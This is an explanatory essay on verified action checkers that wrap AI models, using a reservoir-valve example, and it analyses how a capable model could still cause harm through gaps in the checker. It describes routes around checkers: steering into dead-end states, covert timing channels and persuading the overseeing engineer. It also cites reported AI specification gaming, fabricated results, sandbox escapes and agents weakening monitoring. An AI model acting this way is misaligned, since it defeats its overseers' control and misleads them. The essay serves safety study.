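# How capable AI models can get around verified action checkers

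## Wrapping an unverified model in a verified checker

A verified action checker (the *checker*) is a small program that stands between an AI model (the *wrapped model*) and whatever the model operates, such as a bank account, a computer network, or a machine. The checker compares each action the model proposes with a formal rule and lets the action take effect only if it meets the rule. Engineers have proved mathematically that the checker applies the rule correctly, but they have proved nothing about the model, which may be of any size and come from any supplier.

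In each cycle, the wrapped model picks an entry from the *action interface*, a fixed list of typed actions that should be its only means of affecting the world. "Typed" means that each action has a set form with named fields and permitted values, so a program can read it without interpreting ordinary language. The checker then evaluates the action using a *world model*, a mathematical description of what each action may cause, and a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes or sequences of actions are forbidden. Its builders supply both beforehand. If nothing that could happen according to the world model would violate the specification, the checker permits the action. Otherwise, the checker refuses it and a *fallback* takes over. The fallback is a trusted action or a simple controller that may do the job badly but keeps the system safe.

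This approach is attractive because engineers know how to prove properties of ordinary software, including the checker. Nobody can yet do the same for the behaviour of a large neural network. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare the checker to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever the cause. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action the interface allows, so the proof does not depend on the AI's training or goals. An operator can therefore keep the current model or switch to a stronger one without redoing the proof.

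Testing gives no comparable assurance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Testing can reveal faults, but it can't rule out that the testers missed some, and a capable adversary may be better at finding those than they were.

### The reservoir

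The rest of the discussion uses a small example in which an AI system controls the release valve of a reservoir. The reservoir holds 100 units of water, and anything above that spills over the dam. The river brings in between 0 and 6 units an hour. The valve has four positions, which release 0, 2, 4 or 6 units an hour, and it can move by only one position each hour. At the start of each hour, the AI reads the water level and proposes to open the valve by one position, close it by one, or leave it alone. A checker must prevent overflow. The AI also writes reports, which the checker does not evaluate. A duty engineer reads them and can change the limits that the checker enforces.

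The reservoir problem is a larger version of the hot-water tank problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). There the checker had to keep a 100-litre tank from overflowing or running dry, with a valve that had to hold each new setting for at least three seconds. Both problems are harder than they look because the valves respond slowly.

A *trace* is the sequence of actions and events in one run of the system, which here means the valve movements, the inflow and the level in each hour. A *safety property* is a rule on traces such that every trace that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which every possible continuation also breaks it. "The level never exceeds 100" is a safety property, because once the water has topped the dam, nothing that happens later can undo it. "The valve eventually closes again" is not a safety property, because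 however long the valve has stayed open, it might still close later. Specialists in formal methods reserve "safety" for rules of this kind, but Dalrymple and colleagues, like most people in AI, use it for any important requirement on behaviour.

Suppose the level stands at 98 and the valve is closed. No water has spilled, so the system has broken no rule. But the valve can open only as far as its 2-unit position this hour, and the river may bring 6 units, so the level could reach 102. This state is a *dead end*, which means that it is not yet a violation but no available action can guarantee safety. If the level is 90 with the valve closed, opening the valve by one position every hour holds the level to 96 at worst, so that routine can serve as the fallback. The *recoverable region* is the set of all states from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever, whatever the river does. It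 is called the *winning region* when the problem is treated as a game against the environment, and it is computed by working backwards from the forbidden states.

The checker's safety depends on the figure of 6 units. If the river never brings more than that, the world model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and possibly more. The extra possibilities don't make the checker less safe, but they can make it refuse an action that is in fact harmless, which is called a *false block*. In a dry August, for example, the river may never bring more than 1 unit, yet the checker will still refuse to leave the valve closed at high levels because the model allows for 6.

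The proof also assumes *effect exclusivity*, which means that every external effect available to the wrapped model passes through the checked interface. If the AI could also reach the valve through a maintenance login, the dam would be at risk even though the proof was correct. Moon and Varshney state this assumption explicitly and leave effects outside the interface to other defences, such as sandboxes that confine the whole process. They also exclude the truthfulness of what an AI writes, because no rule about typed actions can settle it. The proof therefore doesn't cover whether the AI's reports to the duty engineer are true.

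### From shields to guaranteed safe AI

Checkers of this kind first entered AI through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these could do harm, such as emptying a tank. Alshiekh and colleagues called their checker a *shield* and described two places to put it. A shield placed before the learner lists the actions that are safe at that moment. One placed after the learner replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one and lets the rest pass. The second version works even on a finished system that will not be retrained, and the learner needs no information that a shield is present. In both versions, the shield interferes only where the environment, as modelled, could otherwise force a violation. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea further back, to monitors that watch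 running programs and to the formal supervision of control software in engineering.

A shield built this way needs a model of its environment in advance, but reinforcement learning usually starts without one. *RECREG* (2026) tries to close that gap. In one of its modes, the system estimates the danger of each action directly, without an explicit model. The estimate is guaranteed to converge after enough learning, which is a weaker guarantee than the shield's for a dam that must not overflow in its first week.

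Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea from controllers to AI in general. Their argument relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. The proof checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. Society could therefore require even an inscrutable AI to provide a proof of safety with each action it recommends, and a simple trusted program could check the proof without having to assess the AI's motives. Even a very intelligent system could not prove something false, though it could find proofs that no human would find.

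They wanted to build the checking into hardware. Under what they call a *provable contract*, secure hardware verifies that an action complies with a formal specification before a device carries it out. A DNA synthesiser, drone or AI chip would not run without a valid proof. Their plan also goes beyond wrapping a model. They expected that most of the powerful systems people finally deploy would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and conventional code with a proof attached would then replace the networks. Putting a checker around an unmodified model is the less demanding part of the proposal, and it guarantees nothing about what happens inside the model.

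Dalrymple and colleagues turned these ideas into a general framework, which they named guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which supplies evidence that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. By their definition, a system counts as guaranteed safe if it carries a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

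- The specification encodes the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a proof, a bound on probability or some comparable assurance that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them.

The definition covers both a proof about an entire system before anyone switches it on and a checker that approves outputs one at a time. It also allows probabilities, which the reservoir example has not used so far. The framework ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Ordinary testing is level 1 or 2.

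Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can account for errors in the world model, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over many steps, this bound is useful only if ε is very small. The reservoir example has 8,760 steps a year. The bound for a year is about 99.1 per cent if ε is one in a million, but below 0.02 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

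They also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where others can dispute them. That seems right. Their other reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing as a defence of checkers, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read, while the checker runs on a cruder one.

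### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the framework paper, designed the programme and initially ran it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed building a *gatekeeper*, an AI-assisted system that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's behaviour and keep the agent within agreed limits. ARIA said it wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

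In the main version of the plan, AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, other models would search for proofs, and a training process would produce a neural network simple enough to verify. One sample specification required a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI would harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Dalrymple also described a version closer to the reservoir, in which the verifier must certify before each action that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The previous step's certificate has already established that the backup can bring the system to safety from there, so the safety of the whole run follows by induction.

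The programme had three technical areas: languages and tools for models and proofs, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Its aims were as much political as technical. Dalrymple thought countries and companies might agree to use frontier AI only inside such safeguards if the safeguards could be ready in under 15 years and preserve more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

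In November 2025 ARIA changed its plans. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. The machine-learning area was going to pay a dedicated team to develop skills that he now expected general models to acquire anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, and later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems.

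Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead, and she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight such projects, worth £22 million together, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android phones. In an open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for security software with machine-checked proofs and promises that a separate team will attack each finished system.

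Neither reason for the pivot concerns whether checkers work. ARIA still funds work on containing agents, and Ammann's plan still includes controllers with a verified monitor and a backup. But ARIA no longer expects gatekeepers to become the agreed condition for deploying powerful AI. Only some operators will use checkers, and the models they wrap will be much stronger than those the programme's founders had in mind.

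At the reservoir, such a model could still cause harm in five ways. It could use valve movements that the checker allows to leave the reservoir in a state where every valve position risks an overflow. It could make several releases, each within the limits, that together flood a village left out of the specification. It could encode confidential information in the timing of the valve, in a pattern visible only when several runs are compared. It could write reports that persuade the duty engineer to raise the limit. Finally, the valve could jam or the gauge could stick, so that what happens to the water differs from the action the checker approved.

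## What the proof guarantees, and when capability matters

All five of these harms can occur even if the proof is correct. What a proof of this kind establishes explains why. Moon and Varshney's proof is a good one to study because they state their assumptions openly and a computer has checked the argument. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier accepts a program only if it can prove the claims attached to it.

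### The theorem

The proof replaces the AI with a *havoc oracle*, which is a Dafny procedure with a declared result type but no code. Since nothing determines the result, the verifier must allow for every value of that type. At the reservoir, the oracle could return "open", "close" or "leave alone" in any hour and in any order, and the proof must hold for every such sequence. A real model, however clever, can only produce sequences that the proof already covers. This includes a model that picks at random, because each of its runs is still one particular sequence.

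Moon and Varshney then describe the software around the oracle as a *labelled transition system*. It has a set of states with one starting state, the typed actions that the AI can return, a set of *boundary events* (the effects that leave the software), and a relation that lists which events and next states may follow each action in each state. Every action in every state must have at least one possible event and next state, so the software can respond to anything the AI proposes. It responds to a forbidden action with an event that has no effect.

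They write two such descriptions. The abstract model briefly describes how a safe system behaves, and the concrete model describes the working program in detail. For the reservoir, the abstract model could hold the water level in units and the valve opening as 0, 2, 4 or 6. The program might store the level in tenths of a unit and the valve position as a code from 0 to 3, along with logs and error messages. Safety is easier to prove in the abstract model, and a second proof then shows that the result also holds for the program.

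A safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on one step, where s is the state before the step, a is the AI's action, e is the boundary event and s′ is the state afterwards. "The level after the step is at most 100" is a rule of this kind that happens to depend only on s′. The rule has an abstract version, Π_M, and a concrete version, Π_I. The theorem rests on two assumptions, both of which Dafny can check:

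- A1: in the abstract model, every step satisfies Π_M, whatever actions the oracle returns.
- A2: the concrete model *refines* the abstract one.

Refinement depends on a rule that matches concrete states with abstract states, and concrete events with abstract events. In the reservoir example, a stored level of 853 and valve code 1 would match a level of 85.3 units with the valve releasing 2. The two starting states must match. Whenever the program takes a step from a concrete state that matches an abstract state, the abstract model must be able to take a step from that abstract state with the same action, a matching event and a matching next state. If that abstract step satisfies Π_M, the program's step must also satisfy Π_I.

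The theorem holds for any run of the program with any AI, by induction on the AI's actions. The program and the abstract model start in matching states. When the AI's first action moves the program to a new state, refinement guarantees that the abstract model can move to a matching state with the same action. The same reasoning applies to every later action, which gives a run of the abstract model with exactly the actions the AI took. By A1, every step of that run satisfies Π_M, so every step of the program's run satisfies Π_I.

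Moon and Varshney call the result a universal guarantee because the argument doesn't depend on how the AI chose its actions. They contrast it with an empirical guarantee, which covers only tested inputs, and a distributional guarantee, which covers inputs drawn from an assumed distribution.

The theorem itself covers only events in the concrete model. A corollary extends it to the world by assuming effect exclusivity, which means that every externally visible effect of the deployed system corresponds to an event in the concrete model. Under that assumption, every such effect obeys the rule. Dafny can't check the assumption, because it depends on how the program connects to its surroundings. The concrete model also leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware behaviour. The guarantee relies on the Dafny verifier and compiler working properly, and on a small piece of code that turns the AI's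 raw output into typed actions.

### What the proof covered in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. A developer lays out the agent's work as a graph. At each node the agent emits an action, and the framework follows the edge whose label matches it. The proof covers the loop that runs these steps, for an interface with four types of action.

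The policy lets the agent read files only inside a designated workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take another step only while its step count is below a fixed limit. From these rules the proof derives three *invariants*, statements that hold in every state the system can reach: every recorded file path begins with the workspace folder, every recorded tool call is on the list, and the step counter never passes its maximum.

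These rules are simple, and the proofs took surprisingly little human labour. Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 doing the reasoning. Each of the four runs on two sample agents used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. It then compiled the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney fed the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

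How useful such a proof is depends on the actions the interface allows. If one of them were "run any shell command", the same kind of proof would still succeed, but it would guarantee little more than that the AI ran shell commands. Even the narrow PocketFlow rules guarantee less than they seem to. The file invariant requires only that the text of the path begin with the name of the workspace folder. It doesn't determine which file the operating system opens when given that path.

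### A specification that passed every test

Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might fail, some real effect might bypass the modelled events, or the policy might not capture what people wanted. Dafny rejects the proof in the first case. The other two problems can occur even when Dafny accepts the proof, and one of them occurred in the experiments.

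A language model that sees the program while writing its specification could simply describe what the program does, and the program would then satisfy the specification trivially. To prevent this, the normal procedure withholds the program from the model while it writes the safety rule. Every specification must also pass three tests. It must parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Verification must fail when the pipeline removes the main inductive claims from the proof, and it must also fail when a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof. If verification succeeded despite either change, the specification would be too weak.

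For comparison, Moon and Varshney also gave the model access to the program while it wrote the rule. One sample agent looked up documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template for safety rules had fields for file paths and tool calls, but none for documents. Without access to the program, the model recorded each document as a tool call and proved that each was on the approved list. This was the right rule, although it mislabeled the documents. With access, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the record of tool calls empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then *vacuously true*, because there were no recorded tool calls. The specification passed all three tests and Dafny verified it, but no rule governed which documents the agent read.

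The tests missed this because they check the structure of the proof, not whether each safety rule ever has anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a test for that, which would have caught this case. That test would still miss a rule that applies to the wrong thing. For example, a reservoir specification that limits the level behind the dam but ignores the river below it would pass, because the reservoir always has a level.

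### Five assumptions

The PocketFlow theorem gets by with few assumptions because its rules concern the checker's own records. People usually want a checker to prevent some harm in the world, and that takes five assumptions:

- *The specification captures the harm.* If flooding the village is a harm, some rule must limit how much water goes downstream.
- *The world model covers the effects.* The river must stay within the model's inflow limit.
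- *Every effect passes through the checker.* This is effect exclusivity.
- *A safe action always exists.* When the checker refuses a proposal, the fallback must be able to keep the system safe from where it stands.
- *The checker's view of the state is right.* The gauge must show the true level, and the valve must be where the checker believes it is.

PocketFlow satisfies the last two almost automatically. If its checker blocks a request to open a file, nothing happens, which is safe, whereas blocking a valve movement at the reservoir can be the worst choice available. The PocketFlow checker also counts steps and tool calls itself, so it hardly depends on outside information, while the reservoir checker relies only on a gauge for the water level.

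An assumption can hold in most situations and fail in a few. For example, the gauge may be accurate up to a certain height but stick above it, or the inflow limit may be right for rain but wrong for rain on melting snow. A *gap* is any situation where an assumption fails, so that an action the checker permits can do harm.

### Why a stronger model might be more dangerous

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. It depends on whether the specification matches the running system, and that is a fact about ordinary code which engineers can audit and repair. This is true as far as it goes, since putting a stronger model behind the checker doesn't create a mismatch that wasn't there before. But whether a mismatch leads to harm depends on whether the model's actions ever reach it. A simple argument suggests that a stronger model makes this more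 likely:

1. At least one of the five assumptions is false somewhere.
2. Some sequence of permitted actions leads there.
3. A more capable model is more likely to find such a sequence.

So the same checker gives less protection around a stronger model.

Let G be the set of permitted action sequences that end in the specified harm. If all five assumptions hold, G is empty, so any model, however capable, has zero probability of causing that harm. But if G contains even one sequence, the proof places no limit on how likely a given model is to choose it.

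The plausibility of the first premise depends on the system. It is hard to see how the PocketFlow step limit could fail without a fault in the hardware or underlying software. The premise is much safer to assume for systems that involve rivers, people or large amounts of other software. Anderson and Needham point out in *Programming Satan's Computer* that cryptographic protocols may exchange only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. The software beneath a checker has the same problem on a larger scale. Moon and Varshney mention a security flaw in the Linux kernel that went undisclosed for nearly a decade, until April 2026. Many of the sandboxes meant to enforce effect exclusivity run on that kernel.

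The second premise can be false even when the first is true. If the gauge sticks only above 97 and the checker never lets the water rise past 90, the faulty gauge does no harm. A generous margin can protect against errors that nobody knows about, and so can a narrow interface, because it gives the model fewer ways to reach a gap. But neither restricts the model as much as it seems to. Choosing among three options once an hour already allows about 282 billion sequences of valve movements in a day. An agent that can write and run code has vastly more sequences available, and nobody can list all their outcomes.

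The third premise can hold even if the model doesn't want to do harm. Suppose the operator scores the reservoir AI on how much water it can deliver in summer, and the gauge sticks at 85. Whenever the true level is higher, the checker still receives a reading of 85 and allows the valve to stay closed. An AI that keeps the reservoir at 60 will never encounter the fault. One that tries different policies and keeps whichever scores best will discover that above 85 the refusals stop and the stored water keeps increasing. It will fill the reservoir to the top without intending to flood anyone, and perhaps without representing the gauge as faulty.

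Something similar happens in training. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores tend to go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), optimising agents directly for a visible reward reliably raised that reward but failed to improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse.

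### Random error and selection

Engineers have long dealt with random faults, and they accept a system if its parts fail rarely enough. Security engineers face what Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as an intelligent adversary who repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time. The reservoir AI in the last example is not an adversary, but its search has part of the same effect. The search leads to the place where the checker is wrong because the score is highest there.

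Dalrymple and colleagues offer the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ for world models that may contain errors, but an operator can rely on it only if ε is the error rate for the steps the system actually takes.

Suppose engineers estimate ε by making random valve movements in ordinary weather and comparing the results with the world model. They find the model wrong in one step in a million, so the bound for 1,000 steps is about 99.9 per cent. But suppose the model is always wrong at high water during snowmelt and always right otherwise. One in a million is then an average over the valve movements the engineers chose and the weather they had. An AI that prefers high water during snowmelt will act where ε is 1, and the bound there is zero.

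To rely on the bound with a capable model, engineers would need a value of ε that holds for every permitted action in every state the model could reach. Testing can rarely provide one because it mostly yields averages. A sound overapproximation avoids this problem because it has no errors of this kind for the AI to select, but it produces more false blocks. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that if a world model is accurate only in certain conditions, the specification should require the system to stay in them. At the reservoir, the checker could keep the level between 30 and 80, where engineers have tested everything, but the operator would lose the use of the remaining capacity.

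They also recognise the danger of selection when they require that a safety specification can be satisfied completely, which is meant to relieve what they call optimisation pressure. Once the level is safely below 100, the system gains nothing by lowering it further. That removes one source of pressure, but the wrapped model also has a task, and its score on that task may have no upper limit, as when delivering more water in summer is always better.

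An AI that chooses its actions selectively can be far more likely to find a gap than one that acts at random. Suppose one action sequence in a million hits a gap. If an AI tries 1,000 sequences at random, the probability that at least one hits the gap is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the gap requires 13 particular valve movements in a row. With three choices each time, there are about 1.6 million possible sequences, so this gap is roughly as rare. But an AI that can tell after each movement whether it is getting closer needs to try at most three options at each of 13 points, so it will always find the gap within 39 trials.

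Software testers meet the same contrast. *Random Testing for Security* gives the example of code that runs only when a certain 32-bit number equals 10. A random input has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of reaching it. The method in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* instead runs the program once on an ordinary input and records the conditions that the input met. It then negates these conditions one at a time and uses an equation solver to find inputs that satisfy each negated condition. In this example, the solver would produce 10 almost immediately.

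Both of these searches work because there are clues. If the gap were like a password, with no sign of progress until the whole sequence was right, a directed search over a million equally likely possibilities would also succeed only about 0.1 per cent of the time in 1,000 tries. So the third premise is true to the extent that gaps leave clues a capable model can use. In practice they often do, since such a model can read documentation and source code, knows how similar systems have failed, and can learn from measurements. It also learns a little more about where the boundary lies each time the checker refuses an action.

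### Whether present models look for gaps

A model that can find a gap won't necessarily use it. Most of the evidence on whether models tend to use gaps comes from *specification gaming*, in which a model takes an action that scores highly but that its developers and users did not intend. Unlike a checker, a test's scoring program rewards the model as well as judging it. But both apply a fixed rule that stands in for what people want.

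In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave frontier models eight kinds of task in which they could game the specification. Every model did so at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In one task, the AI is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. Each of those entries is an ordinary use of the sales tool, so a checker that looked only at the form of the action would let it through. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed specifications more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the task, or allowing them to give up, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

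*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with software tools and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. One task was to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. The automatic check tested only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. One AI read the checking program, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. Explicit reasoning accompanied 72 per cent of the exploits and often presented them as legitimate ways to solve the problem. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to files that the task didn't need, cut the exploits by almost 88 per cent without reducing success at the tasks.

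None of this proves that capability itself makes models worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model with the rate of 13.9 per cent, has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-V3, whose rate was 0.6 per cent. The difference therefore comes from later training, not from size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long programming tasks, where stronger models had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, although none eliminated it.

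Task difficulty helps reconcile these findings. A stronger model can more often do a given task honestly, so it has less need to exploit a gap. But Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks produced more of them on versions where honest solutions were more difficult. People buy stronger models to give them harder work. A company that upgrades its model may well see fewer exploits if it keeps the same tasks, but it may not if it also assigns harder ones.

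*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an evidence review, says that the main uncertainty is now whether models would game specifications under natural conditions, rather than whether they can. AI companies have published some evidence on this. In a report that covers its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic says that certain unwanted actions made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, and that these were attempts to complete the user's task rather than to serve a separate goal. OpenAI had published 19 incidents of unauthorised behaviour by its models by mid-October 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later, it disclosed that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents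 weakened internal monitoring system*. Forlini also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that automatic graders probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training at OpenAI because they failed to detect it. If he is right, the models could have learned to cheat without anyone giving them a hostile goal.

The most direct measurement comes from tests that Anthropic published in November 2026 with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the AI could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

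Over the same period, the models became better at finding weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser. Yet the models became less likely to use this ability in the sandbox, which counts against the claim that stronger models necessarily exploit more gaps.

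It is less reassuring for someone who runs a checker. If a gap exists, safety depends on the model's inclination not to use it, which the proof was supposed to make irrelevant. The risk also accumulates in a system that works all day. At a rate of 3.1 per cent, 100 independent tasks of the kind Anthropic used would produce at least one escape with a probability of about 96 per cent. Ordinary tasks seldom leave escape as the only solution, so the real rate should be much lower. But Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

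## States from which every permitted action is harmful

A wrapped model can make only valve movements that the checker permits and still bring the reservoir to a state where no available action can guarantee safety.

A dead end may not lead to a violation, because the river may run low for a few hours and let the level fall. But no valve position can now rule out a spill. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The controller has to slow the car long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect a fall.

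### Working backwards from the overflow

A smaller reservoir makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Suppose it holds 10 units, the river brings 0 to 3 units an hour, and the valve has four positions, numbered 0 to 3 for the units they release each hour. As before, the valve can move by one position at the start of each hour. With 11 whole-number levels and four valve positions, there are 44 states in which no water has spilled.

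The following procedure finds the recoverable region:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not violations.
2. Delete every state that has no action keeping all possible next states inside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The procedure must end, because there are finitely many states and every pass but the last deletes at least one. The result is a *fixed point*, meaning another pass would not change it. Every remaining state has an action that can lead only to remaining states, so a controller that always picks such an action stays safe forever. From a state deleted on the nth pass, the river can cause an overflow within n hours whatever the controller does.

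Only the highest inflow matters here, because less water never makes an overflow more likely. With the valve at 0, the best move is to open it to 1, after which the level can still rise by 2. Levels 9 and 10 could overflow within the hour, so the first pass deletes them. With the valve at 1, the best move is to open it to 2, after which the level can rise by 1, so the first pass also deletes level 10 at that position. The second pass deletes level 8 with the valve at 0, because opening the valve there could lead to level 10 with the valve at 1, which the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing.

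| Valve position | Deleted on first pass | Deleted on second pass | Recoverable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 10 | 8 | 0 to 7 |
| 1 | 10 | none | 0 to 9 |
| 2 | none | none | 0 to 10 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 to 10 |

Forty states are recoverable and four are dead ends. The same calculation for the 100-unit reservoir gives a limit of 94 with the valve closed, so 98 was a dead end and 90 was not.

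Suppose a checker looks only one hour ahead and permits any move that cannot cause an overflow within that hour. At level 7 with the valve shut, it lets the AI keep the valve shut, because the level can reach only 10. If the river brings 3 units, the next state is level 10 with the valve at 0. The AI can then leave the valve shut, which could take the level to 13, or open it to 1, which could take the level to 12, and either move may cause an overflow.

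A checker that uses the recoverable region forces the valve open at 7. The level is then 9 at worst with the valve at 1, and two more openings hold it at 10. The checker also forces the valve open at 5 and 6, because an hour with the valve shut could raise the water to 8 or 9. In a dry month these are false blocks, and the operator loses water that the reservoir could have kept.

An AI scored on stored water does best by keeping the valve shut for as long as the one-hour rule allows, which brings the water to level 7. An AI that was actually trying to cause a flood could check the weather forecast and make the same permitted choice in the hour before a storm.

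This mistake is easy to make in a definition. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied *run time assurance*, their term for monitors that correct a learning agent's unsafe control actions. They define the set of states to stay in as those from which some action leads to a state that breaks no constraint. Read literally, this includes level 8 with the valve at 0, which is a dead end. The definition should require the action to lead to a state in the set. One of their monitors, for a balancing pendulum, checks much further ahead than the definition requires. It simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps under a backup controller, and intervenes if any of those steps is unsafe.

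### Shields and backup controllers

Software can do most of this calculation. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that builds a shield to enforce a short list of critical rules on a hardware design too complex to verify. One example is the controller for traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green at the same time, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before the green light switches from one road to the other. The method treats these rules as a game between the system and its environment, computes the winning region, and turns a winning strategy into a circuit.

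The shield must also change the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible, since the design may have good properties that nobody wrote down. This is harder than enforcing the rules because the right correction can be ambiguous. If the faulty output is green for both roads, it doesn't show which legal output the design should have given, so the shield keeps track of all the possibilities. Bloem and colleagues allow the shield to deviate for at most k steps after an error. If a second error comes during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits how far it deviates from the design. Their method assumes the design is usually right, which suits a circuit with rare bugs. If a wrapped model constantly proposed forbidden actions, the rules would still hold, but the shield would no longer keep its interference minimal.

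Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to learning agents. For their hot-water tank, they combined the specification with a rough model of the water to get a game of 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the inflow when the level is above 93 litres, because the inflow must then stay open for at least three seconds at up to 2 litres a second, and perhaps nobody will be drawing water. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

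The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, needs less calculation. It pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out that this switch interferes more than a shield does, because the simple controller substitutes one particular action, while a shield would let the agent choose any safe one.

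The region also depends on how good the backup is. Suppose the small reservoir's backup controller opens the valve by one position and then rests the motor for an hour before opening it again. If the valve starts at 0, the water can rise by 2, 2, 1 and 1 units before the valve is fully open, so this backup can cope only if the water starts at level 4 or below. The AI could then leave the valve shut only at level 0 or 1. With a backup that opens the valve by one position every hour, the AI could leave it shut at any level up to 4.

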